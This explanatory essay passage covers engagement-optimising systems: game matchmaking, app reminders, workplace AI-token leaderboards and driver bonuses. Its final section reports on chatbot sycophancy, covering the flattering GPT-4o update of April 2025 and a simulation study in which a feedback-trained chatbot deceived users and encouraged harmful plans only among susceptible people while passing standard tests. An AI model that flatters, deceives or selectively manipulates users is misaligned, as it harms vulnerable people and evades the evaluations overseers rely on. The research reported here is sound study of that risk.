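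A more recent model plans whole sequences of matches. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) reports that, on data from 5.4 million games at the chess site Lichess, this raised predicted engagement by 4–6% over skill-based matching. That figure, too, was calculated from past games, not measured in a live trial. The underlying study, *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, also considers bots, which let a player win without another person losing. It finds that better matching can reduce the number of bots a game needs.

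*EOMM* notes that a company could replace churn as the objective with playing time or spending. The pairing algorithm would stay the same, but if the objective were spending, players would win when a win made them more likely to pay.

### What games companies have disclosed

Evidence from live games comes mainly from the companies that run them, and it is more favourable to fair matches. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) covers *Call of Duty*, a series of shooting games usually played in teams. When matching players, the company gives most weight to connection quality and then to waiting time, with skill among several lesser factors. According to VGC's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024), the company loosened the skill rules for half of *Modern Warfare III*'s North American players in early 2024 without telling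 players.

Activision tested looser skill matching on some players. After a month, the least skilled 90% of them were less likely to return within 14 days than players under the usual rules, while the most skilled 10% were more likely to return. 80% of players quit matches more often, and team matches won by more than 30 points became more common at every skill level. Activision also tested stricter skill matching. Quitting fell for 90% of players, but the best players had a worse experience, and the company did not adopt the change.

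Activision has an interest in defending its system, which many players dislike, but the results make sense. Loose matchmaking rules let strong players beat weak ones easily, and the players who lose this way outnumber those at the top. Activision also predicts that the game would gradually empty, as each group of departing players left someone else at the bottom, but a month's test is too short to show this.

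Engagement still influences *Call of Duty*'s matchmaking, though less directly than in *EOMM*. Activision told players that neither time played nor money spent affects who they play against, according to MP1st's *Modern Warfare 3 SBMM Update*. But the company judges its matchmaking rules partly by how long people keep playing, because it has no direct measure of fun. It checks this proxy with surveys, and players report less fun where quitting and lopsided matches are common. The company uses this approach to pick one rule for everybody, rather than to predict which player is about to leave and find her an opponent she can beat.

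*CUPID* (2024) reports a similar result from a live test in a team battle game. The test added a second round of matching to make matches fairer and give more people the position they wanted to play. More players then went on to play another match.

Game companies still disclose only part of how they match players. *Modern Warfare 4* came out in October 2026, apparently with skill-based matching only, and its multiplayer director said the studio was not discussing exact specifics (Kotzer, 2026, *Modern Warfare Director Says 'Perfect' Matchmaking A Pipe Dream*). Companies may also match players on traits other than skill. *Arc Raiders* gives players an aggression rating based on the fights they choose to start, according to GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes it official*.

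Players can't work out the matchmaking rules from their own results. In five perfectly even matches, about 3% of players will lose all five by chance and another 3% will win all five. One-sided matches don't prove manipulation either. The operators of *Apex Legends*, another shooting game, ran a trial in 2026 to reduce mismatches and found that it made them worse, as Kaneko (2026) reports in *『Apex Legends』の“格差マッチ”改善実験、「むしろ悪化した」との運営報告* ("*Apex Legends* trial to fix mismatches 'made them worse', operators report").

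### Duolingo's reminder bandit

Reminders are easier to personalise than opponents, because a reminder that suits one user does not require another player to lose. Duolingo used to pick its daily practice reminder at random from a pool of prewritten templates. It replaced this with a bandit algorithm, which tries different templates and gradually favours those that most often lead to a lesson. The data Duolingo released record whether the learner finished a lesson within two hours of the reminder.

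Templates are hard to compare fairly because some make sense only on a Monday or for a learner with a streak. People with long streaks will probably do a lesson whatever the message is, so a template about streaks would look very effective because of who receives it. The engineers therefore compared learners who received a template with learners who were eligible for it but received a different one.

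People also tire of a good message. An ordinary bandit would find the best template and send it every day, so Duolingo's version subtracts a penalty that fades with time:

score today = usual score − *g* × 0.5^(*d*/*h*)

Here *d* is the number of days since the learner last saw the template, *g* is the size of the penalty and *h* is the number of days it takes to halve. Suppose a template has a usual score of 5, with *g* = 4 and *h* = 7. The day after a learner sees it, its score is about 1.4. The score rises to 3 after a week, and until then any template she hasn't seen lately that scores more than 3 will rank above it.

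Duolingo developed the method with records of about 200 million reminders. In live experiments, the method raised daily users by 0.5%, lessons completed by 0.4% and retention of new users by 2%, according to Yan. Many newcomers who wanted to learn a language but were forgetting to practise probably welcomed the change.

But the bandit, like any other test of reminders, can favour a message that works by making learners feel guilty. Duolingo jokes that most people have swiped away one of its reminders and "probably felt a bit guilty in the process". The two-hour rule counts a reminder as a success if the learner does the lesson in that time, even if the reminder annoyed them, and as a failure if they practise the next morning instead.

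Other companies include some of the cost of annoying people. Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, estimated how a person's weekly number of notifications would affect her later activity:

expected activity = P(unsubscribes) × activity after unsubscribing + P(stays subscribed) × activity while subscribed

A company can get more visits by sending fewer notifications, because extra notifications can lead users to unsubscribe. Suppose a user visits on 3.0 days a week with three weekly notifications and 3.1 days with seven, as long as she stays subscribed. If she unsubscribes, she visits on one day a week. If her chance of unsubscribing is 2% with three notifications and 10% with seven, her expected visits are 2.96 days with three and 2.89 with seven. Yan reports that Pinterest cut notifications by 6–24% and increased measures of activity on the site by 1–3%. In *Is now a good time?*,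 O’Brien, Wu and colleagues at Twitter improved retention in a live experiment by using reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards over a series of decisions, to choose when to send notifications.

Considering longer-term effects in this way spares users some pointless interruptions. But the system counts annoyance only if it makes users less active or leads them to unsubscribe, so users who tolerate the messages get no relief.

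### Health apps and the user's own goals

Health apps use similar algorithms to decide when to suggest a walk and how ambitious a target to set. Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, observe that earlier algorithms maximised one outcome for everybody, such as steps, calories lost or lower stress. A human coach would start by asking what the client wanted. People don't all want to maximise their steps, and they may give up if an app judges them against a goal that is too ambitious or isn't theirs.

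Their design separates what works from what the user wants. The app learns from everyone's data how a message affects steps, sleep or other outcomes. It then scores the predicted outcomes with each user's own reward:

reward = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ

Each *U* measures how far one goal or preference is met, and the weights *w* add up to 1. A user can ask for no prompts on weekdays, set a higher step target at weekends or change her goals later.

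For example, a woman who wants to walk 8,000 steps a day and dislikes notifications might give the step goal a weight of 0.7 and a day without a notification a weight of 0.3. She gets partial credit on the step goal if she walks fewer than 8,000 steps.

| Day | Message | Predicted steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7,000 | 0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 = 0.91 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 7,800 | 0.7 × 0.975 = 0.68 |
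| Slow | No | 2,000 | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.48 |
| Slow | Yes | 6,000 | 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.53 |

An app that maximises steps would message her on both days. If it used her own reward instead, it would message her only on the slow day, when the message would have a large effect.

The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling. For each decision, it draws one plausible set of effects from its current estimates, picks the action that would have the highest reward if those effects were true, and then updates the estimates with the result. When the estimates are uncertain, the draws vary, so the algorithm keeps trying different actions. Mandyam and colleagues prove that adding personal goals to this method raises the worst-case loss from learning by at most a constant factor. In two simulators, one for daily steps and one for gym visits, the algorithm outperformed both one that learned separately for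 each user and one that ignored personal goals.

Those users are simulated, and the method assumes that each person's goals are already known. Real users may set a target on 1 January that they no longer want by March. A live trial would also have to account for messages losing their effect. In HeartSteps, an earlier study of walking prompts, well-timed suggestions raised step counts at first, but the gains shrank over time.

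### Messages that machines write

A language model removes the need for a fixed pool of templates. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, tested this in a 30-day study in which 54 people took an active part. Each day, participants described their circumstances, and one of five methods, assigned at random, produced a message encouraging them to be active. Two methods used fixed templates, one selecting them at random and the other with a bandit algorithm. In the other three, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the message, and in one of those the bandit algorithm first chose the type of message.

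Participants rated the model's messages 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5 on average and the templates 2.6 to 2.8. The bandit made little difference to either, though it had few ratings to learn from. The templates were much shorter, so people may have been rewarding length and detail as much as personal relevance.

Higher ratings didn't clearly lead to more motivation. Only 28 people completed matching surveys at the start and end. They reported less guilt about not exercising but agreed more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The final survey also fell in an exam month.

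Messages about what people lose by being inactive got the lowest average rating, 2.93, compared with 3.74 for messages about the benefits of exercise. A bandit algorithm that learns from ratings would therefore send fewer warnings about loss. One that learns from behaviour might send more of them, if people dislike the warnings but act on them, as some do when warned that they are about to lose a streak.

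Marketing systems already make these choices for millions of people. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, report an 11-month trial of software agents made by their employer, Aampe. The trial aimed to win back lapsed users of a delivery app and had a total audience of about 8.8 million. The agents assembled messages from parts written by marketers, and chose when to send them and whether by email, text message or push notification. A randomly chosen tenth of the audience got the app's usual messages instead.

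In the first four months, while marketers kept supplying and revising the parts, days on which people opened the app from a push notification rose by 65%. Days with any engagement rose by 2.8% and days with a purchase by 0.3%. Over the next seven months, the agents worked alone. The increase in app opens was still 57%, but the effect on purchases was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the extra opens evidently led to no purchase, and many may have replaced visits that people would have made anyway. The main change for users was that they responded to many more notifications.

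The trial did not use a language model to write the messages. Jeunen and colleagues see that as the natural next step, and cite work reporting success in practice with notifications written by language models. Using a model would make messages harder to check. Duolingo's staff can read every template and test it on a small group first, but nobody can read millions of individual messages. If a model learned that a hint of reproach worked on lonely users late in the evening, the pattern might be visible only to someone who compared thousands of messages.

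### When the same algorithm helps and when it exploits

Two players may each have lost three matches by eleven at night. One is a beginner who would enjoy the game if she won now and then. The other has to get up at six and has twice promised herself that this match would be her last. A churn model may rate them equally likely to quit, and the algorithm would then keep both playing by giving them the same easy opponent. The beginner benefits, but the other player stays for a match she would reject on reflection, and the company exploits her if it profits from her playing on.

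How the company defines churn matters here. *EOMM*'s simulation counted players as lost if they didn't play again within eight hours, even if they had just gone to bed. Its churn table used seven days, which gives players time to decide whether the game is worth returning to. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model gives a reason to prefer the longer period, since impulse prolongs a session while the forward-looking self decides whether to return. Duolingo's reward also uses a short period, two hours, but a lesson has a natural end, unlike a series of matches.

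An arranged win can also mislead a player about her skill. People play partly to find out whether they are getting better, and a player who wins after three losses will probably think she is improving. But if she seemed about to leave and the system responded by choosing an opponent she was likely to beat, the win is weaker evidence of her skill than she thinks. Skill-based matching has a milder form of this problem. A player who improves meets better opponents and keeps winning about half her matches, so her results don't show her progress. A visible skill rating would show it.

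A game could adapt Mandyam and colleagues' approach by asking players what they want from an evening's play. A player might choose close matches, a gentle start or no new matches after 11 pm, and the software could look for the best opponents within those limits. The beginner would still get her easier match, and the other player would not be offered another one late at night. A company whose revenue depends on playing time would lose some of that time, at least that night.

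## Scoreboards at work and the production of data

A player can delete a game if she dislikes how it treats her, but an employee who dislikes a ranking at work usually has to put up with it, because if she left she would lose her wages and perhaps her health insurance or visa. If she also wants a promotion, the ranking can appeal to her ambition as well as make her afraid for her job.

Trying to raise a score can be sensible even if the score probably doesn't matter. Suppose an employee can raise hers by doing an hour of pointless work one evening a month, or 12 hours a year. Losing her job would cost her six months' pay, which is what she earns in about 1,000 hours. The pointless work is worth doing if it lowers her yearly risk of dismissal by more than 1.2 percentage points. When layoffs are coming, she may well think it does, even if her manager has told her that nobody looks at the scores.

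The Chinese opinion essay *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* ("When tokens become performance, employees are driven onto a new racetrack", Huxiu, 2026) argues that people who move to another technology company only join another ranking. Its evidence is anecdotal. A friend of the writer described companies that leave engineers to pay for their own AI subscriptions, some costing 2,000 yuan a month.

### Ranking staff by tokens

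In 2026 several technology companies compared employees by how many AI tokens each used. A token is a unit of text that an AI model reads or writes, about four characters or three quarters of an English word. A prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps without waiting for new instructions, can run for hours and use far more.

The best-known ranking was "Claudeonomics", which a Meta employee built and named after Anthropic's model Claude. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete to be* that it covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". In 30 days it logged more than 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee. The top user consumed 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

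Nobody outside Meta knows what this cost. Munis calculates that the top user's tokens would have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. At the same rate, the whole company's tokens would have cost about $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates the company's total at $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, which implies an average of about $15 per million tokens. He expects that Meta gets a discount but may still have paid over $100 million.

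The board was unofficial, but employees had reason to think that their AI use mattered. Meta's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January the company began offering its best performers bonuses of 200% or more. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". That engineer may have more work worth giving to agents and use more tokens as a result, so the example doesn't show that using more tokens would make other people more productive.

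Claudeonomics went offline two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. A notice on the page attributed the shutdown to the leak of its data. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. Meta also has an official token dashboard for software engineers.

Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI tool for developers. Some employees had AI agents do needless tasks to raise their rank, according to a Financial Times report summarised in HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. "Tokenmaxxing" is the industry's name for using as many tokens as possible.

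Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that Amazon had told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching. The Decoder quoted one employee as saying, "Managers are looking at it." Another told 404 Media about cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had also set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, so managers had a reason to care about the figures even if they didn't affect reviews.

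Amazon closed Kirorank on 29 May and, according to Fortune (2026), said only some employees had used it. Its explanations varied. The internal announcement said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff it had raised costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". In a statement reported in heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon said that a group of employees had created the ranking and that it was never an approved tool.

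Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. It should be harder to inflate than a token count, although an engineer might still raise it by splitting one change into several releases.

### How people pad their numbers

Fear can lead people to pad their AI use even if they don't care about winning. Gergely interviewed a fairly new engineer at Microsoft who didn't want to get onto the company's leaderboard but was afraid of appearing to use too little AI. The engineer asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, though this took ten times as long. The engineer also had the AI build prototypes of features nobody planned to release, asked for a few revisions and threw them away.

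At Salesforce, a widget on engineers' computers showed their AI spending and the minimum the company expected, which was $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. Engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent. Many used this to find the average and then spent slightly more. If everyone spends 5% more than last month's average, the average rises 5% a month, or about 80% in a year, even if nobody has more use for AI than before.

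Some of the waste also created work for other people. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that careless AI-written code had caused some outages, and one suspected that a colleague who caused such an outage had cared more about producing code than about its quality. Accounts from a few people can't establish what share of token use was padding.

Shopify, which runs software for online shops, had an earlier token leaderboard and says it worked well. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, checks what the biggest spenders are doing, so anyone who climbed the board by running pointless tasks would have to explain them. The company has since renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off a user's access when their spending jumps within a day, until they confirm that the spending was intentional. Thawar finds it more informative to look at which developers have the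 highest cost per token, because they have tended to be doing in-depth work.

By the summer, rising bills were turning companies against rewarding token use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*. A consultant at Bain said token costs at the big companies her firm advises were doubling almost every other month. In the same article, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compares token counts with the old practice of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote.

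Unlike compulsive use of a consumer app, padding AI use at work usually hurts the employer, which pays for both the employee's wasted time and the tokens. Only the companies selling the AI clearly gain, although Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are also heavily invested in the technology they want their employees to use.

### Usage data and layoffs

A usage count can also hurt employees who ignore it, if their employer uses it to decide whom to lay off. Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company on 13 July 2026, after it had announced about 8,000 layoffs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. They allege that Meta chose whom to lay off with the help of token-usage dashboards, keystroke and activity records, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*).

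All 26 had taken legally protected leave. The complaint, quoted by HR Grapevine (2026), argues that an employee on twelve weeks' leave cannot accumulate "AI-token consumption" or code at the same rate as a colleague who is present throughout. For example, if two people each use 10 million tokens per week worked, and one is on leave for 12 weeks out of 26, her total is 140 million tokens and her colleague's is 260 million. Dividing each total by weeks worked would remove the difference. The complaint alleges that Meta made no such adjustment.

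Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions. Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order on 17 July. *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Meta had used AI to choose whom to dismiss, because the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he also found that they had raised "serious questions" about the merits of their case, but that money could make up for most of the harms they described. The possible loss of immigration status was an exception, and he ordered Meta to explain why it had selected four employees whose visas it sponsored.

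At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to win a preliminary injunction and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). The employees had agreed to arbitration when they joined. Because the process is private and confidential, evidence from one worker's case may never reach others (Reuters, 2026, *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*).

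The allegation is unproven. But an employee who can't find out how her company uses her token count has a reason to keep it high, and the lawsuit has probably made more people aware of this.

### A company that halved its quota

The stories from Meta and Amazon show that people pad their numbers, but not how much useful work is mixed in with the padding. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could measure this in *When Less Is More* because they had the text and time of every query that employees of a large Chinese medical-device company sent to its AI assistant.

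The company opened the assistant to its roughly 5,000 non-production employees on 1 March 2025. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulations. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. Even so, only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short got a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if it kept happening. By the end of April, 46% had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The order applied to every branch at once, so there is no comparison group, but the sudden rise suggests that it led many people to try the tool. This is the best argument for usage targets. Gil Luria, an analyst who told Roytburg he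 was concerned about Amazon's ranking, also said that most people won't change how they work without an incentive.

Many employees did only what the order required. Among those who used the assistant in a given month, 95% sent no more than 220 queries. They also did much of it late in the month. Each of the last working days accounted for 7–8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each working day in the first half.

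After employees complained that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100 in July. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as a new rule, and others treated it as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and fifteen were still enforcing the old target in December. Because the branches didn't all switch at the same time, Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

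| Behaviour of employees who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Sent over 10% more than the target | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

A query counted as repeated only if it exactly matched one that the same person had sent that month, so changing one word each time would have avoided detection. An AI model labelled which queries were personal or off-task, and its labels agreed well with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000.

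The lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries fell by 26.0, about 90% of the total reduction. Work-related queries fell by the other 2.7, a decline too small to distinguish from no change. Queries with the highest score for relevance to work rose by 11.5 per employee.

Sales per salesperson rose by 7% among the more than 500 people for whom the researchers had individual figures. A manager who saw only the total would have concluded that AI adoption had fallen by almost a third.

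The rise in sales is the least certain of these results. The estimate comes from eight branches and has an uncertainty range of roughly 1% to 14%, although leaving out any one branch made little difference. The rise is also surprisingly large given the time saved. If a pointless query takes two minutes, not sending 100 of them saves an employee just over three hours a month, around 2% of her working time. Gong and colleagues suggest that employees may also have used the assistant for more relevant work, or lost less selling time to the rush at the end of the month, but they can't separate these explanations with their data.

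The branches that switched also weren't chosen at random. Before the switch, their staff, AI use and sales trends were similar to those of the branches that didn't switch, which makes it less likely that they were simply better run. The study compares only two targets, so it doesn't show whether 100 is the best number or whether having no target would be better still. A target may be most useful for getting people to try a tool, and the company could then lower or drop it.

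### Quests for drivers

Ride-hailing companies use targets to influence how long drivers work. In a "quest", a driver gets a fixed bonus for completing a set number of trips before a deadline. Suppose she earns $10 a trip after costs, completes two trips an hour, and will get a $90 bonus for 60 trips by Sunday night. The value of continuing to drive depends on how many trips she has left to reach 60.

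| Trips completed | Hours needed to reach 60 | Average pay for those hours, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | $29 an hour |
| 50 | 5 | $38 an hour |
| 58 | 1 | $110 an hour |

After the sixtieth trip, her pay drops back to $20 an hour. The bonus raises her average for the whole week to $23 an hour, but if she stops at 58 trips she gets none of it. The quest therefore gives her the strongest reason to keep driving at the end of a long week, when she is probably most tired. A badge threshold on a website has a similar effect, but the driver may need the $90 for rent.

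The quest is extra pay for a driver who had planned 60 trips anyway. It is worth much less to a driver who works five more hours than she wanted to, or who falls two trips short because of a quiet evening. A company that sets targets from each driver's record could also raise the target to 70 trips the following week, as a league gives a promoted learner harder competition.

Prompts can have a similar effect without a bonus. Noam Scheiber reported in The New York Times in 2017 that when drivers tried to log off, Uber told them they were close to an earnings target. A driver who sets her own targets may find the reminder useful, but if the company picks the target, it can always set another one slightly higher.

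Evidence on ordinary fares suggests that raising pay per trip doesn't always raise hourly pay for long. The economists Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle found that when Uber raised its base fare in a city, drivers' hourly earnings rose at first but returned to about their old level after roughly eight weeks. Drivers were spending less of their working time with passengers. If a quest brings many drivers out on the same evening, they too may wait longer between trips. But the comparison is indirect, because a fare rise applies to every trip, while a quest pays only the drivers who reach the target.

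### Games and work that produce training data

The record of what people do is sometimes worth more to a company than the activity itself, and a designer can then turn producing that data into a game. In the ESP Game, which the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish presented in 2004, two strangers saw the same picture and typed words, scoring when they typed the same one. They couldn't communicate, so the easiest way to agree was to describe the picture. Each match gave the researchers a label that could help computers search for images. The game also banned words that earlier pairs had agreed on, which pushed later players towards more specific labels.

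It was hard to earn points in this game without producing something useful. A token count has no such check, because agents use tokens whether or not their work is useful.

*Pokémon Go*, in which players walk to real places to catch animated creatures, shows how consent can work in a commercial game. Its developer at the time, Niantic, offered players in-game rewards for filming landmarks with their phones. In November 2024 the company said it was using such scans to train a "large geospatial model", an AI system meant to understand physical places. Niantic said that scanning was optional and required visiting a publicly accessible place, and that just walking around while playing did not train the model.

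A player could therefore enjoy the game without supplying any scans. It is less clear whether players who did supply them consented to the later use. Someone who filmed a statue in 2021 for a few virtual items may have known that Niantic would keep the video but not expected the company to train an AI model on it three years later. Whether Niantic exploited her depends on whether she would have refused had she known, and many players might not have minded.

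Employees who use AI at work also produce data that can train models, including traces, which record what someone asked an AI to do, the steps it took and the result. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned companies that they hand over their own data in addition to paying for tokens, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He was promoting Microsoft's alternative at the time.

A long-serving Meta engineer suggested to Gergely that Claudeonomics had a similar purpose, and that Meta wanted the ranking to increase AI use to produce more traces for training its next coding model. This is speculation. The engineer acknowledged that nobody had said so, and Munis reports that an employee built the board independently. Padding would also have made the traces less useful, because a model trained on them would learn partly from prototypes nobody wanted and questions already answered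 in the documentation, unless Meta could filter these out.

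## Chatbots and companions trained on user approval

Ordinary users also supply training data when they rate a chatbot's answers. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and a developer can use these ratings to train the next version to earn more approval. A chatbot can write whatever is most likely to please the person it is talking to, whereas a feed can only choose among posts people have already written.

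Chatbots also give users approval. A woman who posts a photograph of a cake has to wait for other people's likes, while a chatbot can praise her recipe within seconds at any hour. That is harmless if the recipe is good. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise users more than is warranted, and it matters most when users want to know whether they are right.

### How approval enters a chatbot

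Developers differ in the details, but training on approval usually has four steps, and praise can win at each of them.

1. People judge answers. A paid rater picks the better of two answers, or a user gives one a thumbs-up. Someone who asks about her business plan may prefer "this could work" to a list of problems, and she can't yet know which answer is right.
2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements and give every answer a score. If people tended to favour praise, praise will also score well on questions that nobody judged.
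3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A better answer may require knowledge that the chatbot lacks, but it can add praise to almost anything.
4. The company tries the new version on a small group of users. At ChatGPT, staff look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If people return more often to a chatbot that praises them, the flattering version does well here too.

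A mild preference for praise can become a strong habit in the third step. Reward models commonly assume that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where *r* is an answer's score. If people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 60% of the time, the gap between the scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training usually also penalises the chatbot for moving far from its starting point. At the optimum, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.5^*k*, where *k* is larger the less the penalty counts. Suppose the chatbot flattered in one answer out of ten before training.

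| *k* | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 87% |

In the last row, the chatbot gives the candid answer 13% of the time, even though people preferred it in 40% of comparisons. Real training rarely reaches the optimum, and developers add other signals that can favour candour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's training combines signals about whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't disclose how much weight each signal had.

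| Answer to a weak business plan | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the problems | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the other answer once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, though neither answer has changed in quality.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong and changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

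The update's scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before launch measured it. They gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update. An A/B test that measures approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model can score well by pleasing users.

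OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company has not shown how much the thumbs signal contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defended the signal as useful because a thumbs-down usually means an answer has failed.

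After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer a choice of personalities. In August 2025 the company wrote that it judged ChatGPT by whether people got done what they wanted to do, not by time spent. It said it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, but this doesn't measure whether they came back for good advice or for compliments.

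### Training that singles out susceptible users

The GPT-4o update changed the chatbot's manner with so many users that OpenAI noticed within days. A chatbot that behaved badly with only a few users would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced such a model in simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings over several rounds. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and told a customer that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

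In the next experiment, which imitated conversations with a therapist, only 2% of the users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could recognise the 2% from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions used different cues.

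A minority this small can matter because the chatbot can treat users differently. Suppose each user adds 1 point for the kind of answer she likes and subtracts 1 point for the other kind.

| What the chatbot does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 1.00 |

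The third policy scores only 0.04 higher than the second, but its score doesn't drop with the other 98%. A tester who read 100 random conversations would expect to find about two bad ones.

This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they helped little with the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

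The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers instructed to reward bad answers. It therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but it doesn't show how any company's chatbot behaves. Similar harmful behaviour appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, so it wasn't limited to Llama.

### Flattering advice about real quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often commercial chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that the writer of every post had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing acts such as deception and forgery.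 When asked for general advice, they endorsed the user's actions much more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

According to the paper's summary figure, AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, but this seems to be an average of differences in percentage points. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers had picked posts that the forum condemned. The figures for general advice and harmful actions also leave out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of about 3,000 pieces of general advice were counted.

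The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports tests run from March to August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates shouldn't be used to describe the chatbots of late 2026.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and another to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

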